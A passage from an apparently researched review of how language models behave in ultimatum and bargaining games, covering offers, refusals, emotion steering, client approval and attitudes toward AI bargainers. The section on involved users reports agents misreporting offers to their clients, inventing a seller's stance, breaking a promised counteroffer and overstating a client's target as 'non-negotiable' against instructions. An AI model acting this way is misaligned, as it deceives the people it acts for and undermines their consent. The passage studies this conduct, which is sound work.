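The models' explanations in the January version were already evidence for this reading. Mistral, for example, advised a user to keep 1 dollar out of 10 and offer 9 to another AI, so that the user would probably end up with something. Other explanations contained plain mistakes, such as calling the game zero-sum or recommending tit-for-tat when there was only one round. The models that offered very little gave reasoning closer to textbook game theory. Many recommended a tiny positive amount instead of zero, so that the responder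 would not be indifferent between accepting and rejecting.

Fear of refusal can justify offering half the sum, but hardly nine tenths. With the Californian students, an equal split of 10 dollars earns the proposer 4.80 on average, while an offer of 9 earns at most 1. Fear of refusal also can't explain why the large Llama gave away nearly the whole sum when it played for itself against another AI, since a proposer who gives everything away gets nothing even if the responder accepts. Araujo and Uhlig also warn that a model's explanation is not reliable evidence of how it reached its answer.

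A better test is to compare the ultimatum game with the dictator game, in which the other player cannot refuse. Polachek and colleagues had ten models divide money in both games, with 150 answers for each combination of game, stake and starting wealth. A model that gives more only to avoid refusal should give less as a dictator. Five models did so: GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo (at all but the largest stake). The other five, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave more as dictators.

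DeepSeek-R1 almost always gave nothing in the dictator game. In the ultimatum game, its most common offer was one rupee, and its written reasoning was about how little it could offer without being turned down. The risk of rejection may well explain the size of the offers from about half the models, but it can't explain the rest. Polachek and colleagues tested the models only as proposers.

### Answers to actual offers

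In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, Guan, He and colleagues (2025) had language models play both proposer and responder. Each agent's instructions described a person, using details such as age, education and country from an international survey of values. In a single round, proposers offered 41 out of 100 on average, and responders refused low offers much more often than high ones.

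Another 300 pairs played ten rounds. The average offer fell from 40 in the first round to 26.9 in the tenth. The refusal rate rose to 19 percent in round 7 and then dropped to about 2 percent by the end, so responders accepted nearly everything when offers were lowest. This is sensible if they knew the game was about to end, because a late refusal can improve only the few offers that remain. Responders would behave the same way if they had given up on getting better offers.

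Guan and colleagues take the refusals as a sign that the agents reproduce the less calculating side of human bargaining. Since the instructions told each model to play a particular person, the results show what the model has learned about how people behave, but not how it would answer if a company asked it to buy parts. Araujo and Uhlig assigned no characters, and four of the six models they tested had average thresholds below 20 percent.

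In experiments, people refuse unfair offers more often when they are sad or disgusted. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in Qwen3-4B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They induced emotions either by telling the model in its prompt what it was feeling or by adding a pattern associated with the emotion to the numbers inside the network. Sadness and disgust both made the model refuse more unfair offers.

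When prompted to have an emotion, the model reasoned calmly about how someone with that emotion would behave and then behaved that way, often to an extreme. In a separate task, a prompt for mild fear stopped it from gambling altogether. Changing the network's internal numbers had smaller and less reliable effects across the tasks, but they looked more like the effects of emotions on people.

A prompt that describes an agent as sad gives it no reason to turn down 2 dollars for its client. Tak and colleagues warn that someone could use this sensitivity to emotion to manipulate a model's decisions. The researchers induced the emotion themselves, so their experiment doesn't show whether a proposer could do it by attaching a sad story to an offer.

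### Accepting too soon

A responder who accepts a good deal may lose the chance of a better one. In one round of the chip-trading game run by Qian and colleagues, a player who valued blue chips at 30 cents and red chips at 10 cents traded 9 red chips for 9 blue and gained $1.80. On the next turn another player offered 10 blue for 10 red, which would have gained her $2.00, but she couldn't accept because the first trade had left her with only one red chip. Qian and colleagues call this forced regret.

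GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both released in 2024, accepted most offers and often ended up in this position. This is not apparent from the totals, since groups of GPT-4o agents achieved 62 percent of the possible gain in the version with three kinds of chips, slightly more than the human groups did.

Accepting readily can't fully explain why the language models earned less, because the calculating programs in the same study accepted every trade that gained them anything and earned the most. The main difference was in what they proposed. The programs asked for more chips than they gave, while the language models sometimes offered five chips for one and proposed money-losing trades more often than people did. Having the model draft several proposals and then choose among them made little difference. A player that accepts any gain may do well if it also proposes aggressively, because it makes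 up on its own turns for what it gives away on other players' turns. The responder in a pure ultimatum game never proposes, so it can't make up for those losses.

Accepting a deal that is worse than walking away is a clearer mistake. *PieArena* provides only indirect evidence of how common it is. Zhu and colleagues started with 326 models and kept the 13 that passed technical checks, passed the walk-away test in Site Purchase, and accepted no deal worse than their own alternative in a practice negotiation. GPT-5, one of the 13, did at least as well as business students trained in negotiation. But GPT-5 had already passed these tests, so a company that picks a model without such tests can't assume it will show the same restraint.

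### Payoff, fairness and instructions

In most of these experiments the models played for themselves and nobody received the money, so it is unclear whose value a weakly improving offer must not lower. When an agent acts for a user, that value is the user's, but whether an offer lowers it can depend on whether it is judged by her payoff, her wishes about fairness or her instructions.

Suppose an agent is negotiating for Maya over how to split 100 dollars. The final offer gives her 30, and refusing it leaves her with nothing. If only her payoff counts, the agent should accept. If she also dislikes getting less than the other side, as in Fehr and Schmidt's model, the offer is worth 30 − 40α to her, where α measures the strength of that dislike, and the agent should refuse if α is above 0.75. If she has told the agent to refuse anything below 40, it has a reason to refuse whatever her α is.

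Her instruction needs the most interpretation, because the agent can't tell from the number alone why Maya said 40. She may want the other side to know that her agent will refuse anything less, as with Schelling's bet. Taking the 30 would then destroy the commitment she was relying on, and the other side would expect the agent to give way next time. But 40 may also have been her guess at what she could get, in which case obeying her costs her 30 dollars.

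Even without special instructions, models apply different acceptance thresholds when playing for themselves and when advising a user. In Araujo and Uhlig's data, for a 10-dollar split proposed by another AI, DeepSeek-R1's fitted threshold was 19 percent when it played for itself and 13 percent when it advised a user. Gemma's fell from 19 to 11 percent, while the small Llama's rose from 23 to 50 percent. Users may therefore get very different advice about the same offer depending on the model, even though their payoff is the same.

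Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) found in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* that telling a model to be greedy, fair or selfless does not reliably set the lowest offer it will accept. They simulated 2,700 games with six models and five styles of reasoning, covering all nine pairings of greedy, fair and selfless proposers and responders. The two agents had up to five rounds to agree on how to divide 10 dollars, so a responder lost nothing by refusing an early offer.

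When both agents were fair, they always reached a deal. Yadav and colleagues expected a greedy proposer to keep at least 7 dollars and a greedy responder to hold out for at least 6. Together they would need 13 dollars, more than there was to split, yet they reached a deal in 93.7 percent of games. At least one side must have settled for less than its role called for. The agents nearly always chose strategies that sounded right for their role, such as rejecting an unfavorable offer, but the amounts they ended up with did not match that role. Telling an agent to "drive a hard bargain" may therefore change how it talks but not what it will accept. A number would be clearer if the user also says whether it is a limit or a target.

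### When the user stays involved

A user could avoid some of these problems by approving the deal herself. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of this kind of approval in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*. They ran 11,200 negotiations over seven games, each between two copies of the same model. Eight models served as agents, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. Normally, each agent's instructions included its client's preferences. In the main comparison, one agent instead had to learn them in a private chat with a client, played by another language model. The agent could consult the client between offers and needed the client's consent to finalize a deal. If the client refused, the bargaining continued, and if time ran out, both sides got nothing.

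The side with an active client earned 13.7 percent more on average than it did without one. In a 100-dollar version of the ultimatum game where both agents could make offers, the gain was 25.9 percent. If the split would have averaged 50–50 without a client, the side with the client got about 63 dollars and the other side, played by the same model, got at most 37. In two games where the players divided several kinds of items, the client made no significant difference, perhaps because a tougher stance doesn't help an agent find trades that suit both sides.

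Pan and colleagues also tested clients who said less. Some answered the agent's first questions and then replied only with neutral messages such as "I'll leave it to you". Others gave neutral replies from the start.

| Client | Change in payoff | Agent misled or pressured its client | Agent misled, pressured or overpromised the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 2.6% |
| Passive throughout | −0.3% | 8.6% | about 4% |
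| Active at the start only | +7.0% | 8.8% | about 4% |
| Active throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% |

The gain in payoff came from what the client said, since a passive client produced no gain. With an active client, agents on average opened with more demanding offers and conceded in smaller steps. About half the gain remained when the client spoke only at the start, so a user who doesn't want to follow the whole negotiation can get much of the benefit by answering questions beforehand.

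Consent is a weaker safeguard than it appears, because the client never sees the messages between the two agents and relies on her own agent's account of them. Agents misreported the negotiation to active clients in 13 percent of runs. One told its client that the other side had offered 52 dollars when it had offered 48. A client whose minimum was 50 dollars would have consented to a deal that was worse for her than no deal. Another agent told its client that the seller would not lower the price, although the seller had never said so. With a passive client, one agent promised to make a counteroffer, accepted the other side's proposal instead, and then blamed "the system".

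The misreporting had almost no correlation with payoffs, so it looks more like carelessness than a tactic. Its rate ranged from 1.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra to 46 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. A GPT-5.6 model judged the transcripts and another played the clients. This could have favored the GPT agents, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

Agents also presented their clients' targets as firm limits. One client explained that a figure was a goal rather than a floor, and warned the agent against making up a tougher limit. The agent then told the other side that the figure was "non-negotiable". Such overstatement occurred in 3 percent of runs without a client and 17 percent of runs with an active one. It resembles Schelling's example of a bargainer who commits to a limit by making a bet he would lose if he conceded, except that the agent has no such bet to hold it to the limit. Overstatement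 had little connection with higher payoffs, and the client can lose a deal she would have accepted if the other side believes the agent and gives up.

### How people judge a machine that refuses

A human proposer may object to a machine turning down an offer. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked 1,505 Americans how socially appropriate it would be to refuse each offer from 0 to 10 in an ultimatum game. One group judged a game between two people, a second judged a game in which a language model answered for the responder, and a third judged a game in which the model made the offer for the proposer. Participants earned a bonus for matching the most common answer in their group, so the ratings show what people think others approve of.

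Participants gave ratings on a scale of four evenly spaced points, from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate). They rated refusals by a language model about the same as refusals by a person, with no significant difference at any size of offer. If these norms are a good guide, a user who lets an agent refuse unfair offers for her need not expect more disapproval than if she refused them herself.

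Overall, participants found it more appropriate for a person to refuse an offer from the language model than one from another person. The difference came from generous offers of 6 to 10, for which the ratings were 0.12 to 0.17 higher, at most about a quarter of the distance between neighboring answers. For offers of 0 to 5 there was no significant difference. A wish to punish unfairness can't explain this, since an offer of 8 isn't unfair to the responder. Perhaps people think that a machine giving away 8 of its client's 10 has made a mistake, and that it would be wrong to profit from it.

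People did judge low offers from language models more harshly than low offers from people when the recipient couldn't refuse. In a companion experiment, 1,153 people in Britain rated how appropriate different ways of dividing 10 pounds were in the dictator game. They rated an equal split the most appropriate whether a person or that person's language model decided. However, they gave the language model lower ratings for every split in which the other player got 7 pounds or less. The largest difference in ratings was 0.21, when the other player got 4 pounds.

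Actual refusals may not follow these norms. Niszczota and Antoniou cite two experiments from 2025 in which people were more likely to refuse unfair offers from an AI system than from a person. In 2003, Sanfey and colleagues found the opposite with computer proposers. The difference could be because nobody profited from those computers' offers, whereas a language model today may act for someone who does. A user could therefore face more refusals if an agent makes a low offer for her than if she makes it herself.

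### The cost of an AI label

Being seen as an AI can also change the offers an agent receives. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) tested this with 2,234 people in groups of three. In each of ten rounds, a group had two minutes to divide 12 points. Any two players could settle on a division, even one that gave the third nothing. The screen labeled each opponent as Human or AI, but every player was a person, and none of them knew their own label. The players behind the two labels therefore had the same abilities and incentives.

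In mixed groups, players labeled AI earned an average of 0.725 pounds per round, about 18 percent less than the 0.879 pounds earned by players labeled Human. The disadvantage began with the opening offers. When players labeled Human faced one opponent with each label, their first proposals gave 3.33 points to the Human opponent and 2.39 to the AI opponent. Players labeled AI also gave less to the other AI, so proposers with either label showed the bias.

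Players with the AI label earned less than the others, and Godazgar and colleagues attribute 71 percent of the gap to worse terms and 29 percent to exclusion from deals. Labeled players were part of the final deal in 83.5 percent of rounds, compared with 88.2 percent for the others. When they were included, they earned 0.873 pounds, compared with 0.996 for the others. Even in deals that all three players accepted, those with the AI label earned about 0.12 pounds less. The gap did not clearly shrink over the ten rounds.

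Many of the groups read that the AI players were acting for a human. The gap was 0.148 pounds with that description, even though a real person would bear the loss, and 0.160 pounds when the AI players were independent agents. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small benefit, but describing an agent as acting "on behalf of a human" appears to offer little protection to someone deciding whether to send one.

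The participants were all in the United States, and a real agent might bargain better or worse than the people behind the labels. Still, the experiment bears on the value of refusing an offer. A player who turns down 3 points out of 12 risks being left out while the other two divide everything. That risk is greater for a player with the AI label, and her later offers are likely to be smaller, so she may be right to accept 3 points even if a player with the Human label would be right to refuse them. An agent that learned the value of refusal from deals between people would set its minimum acceptable offer too high.
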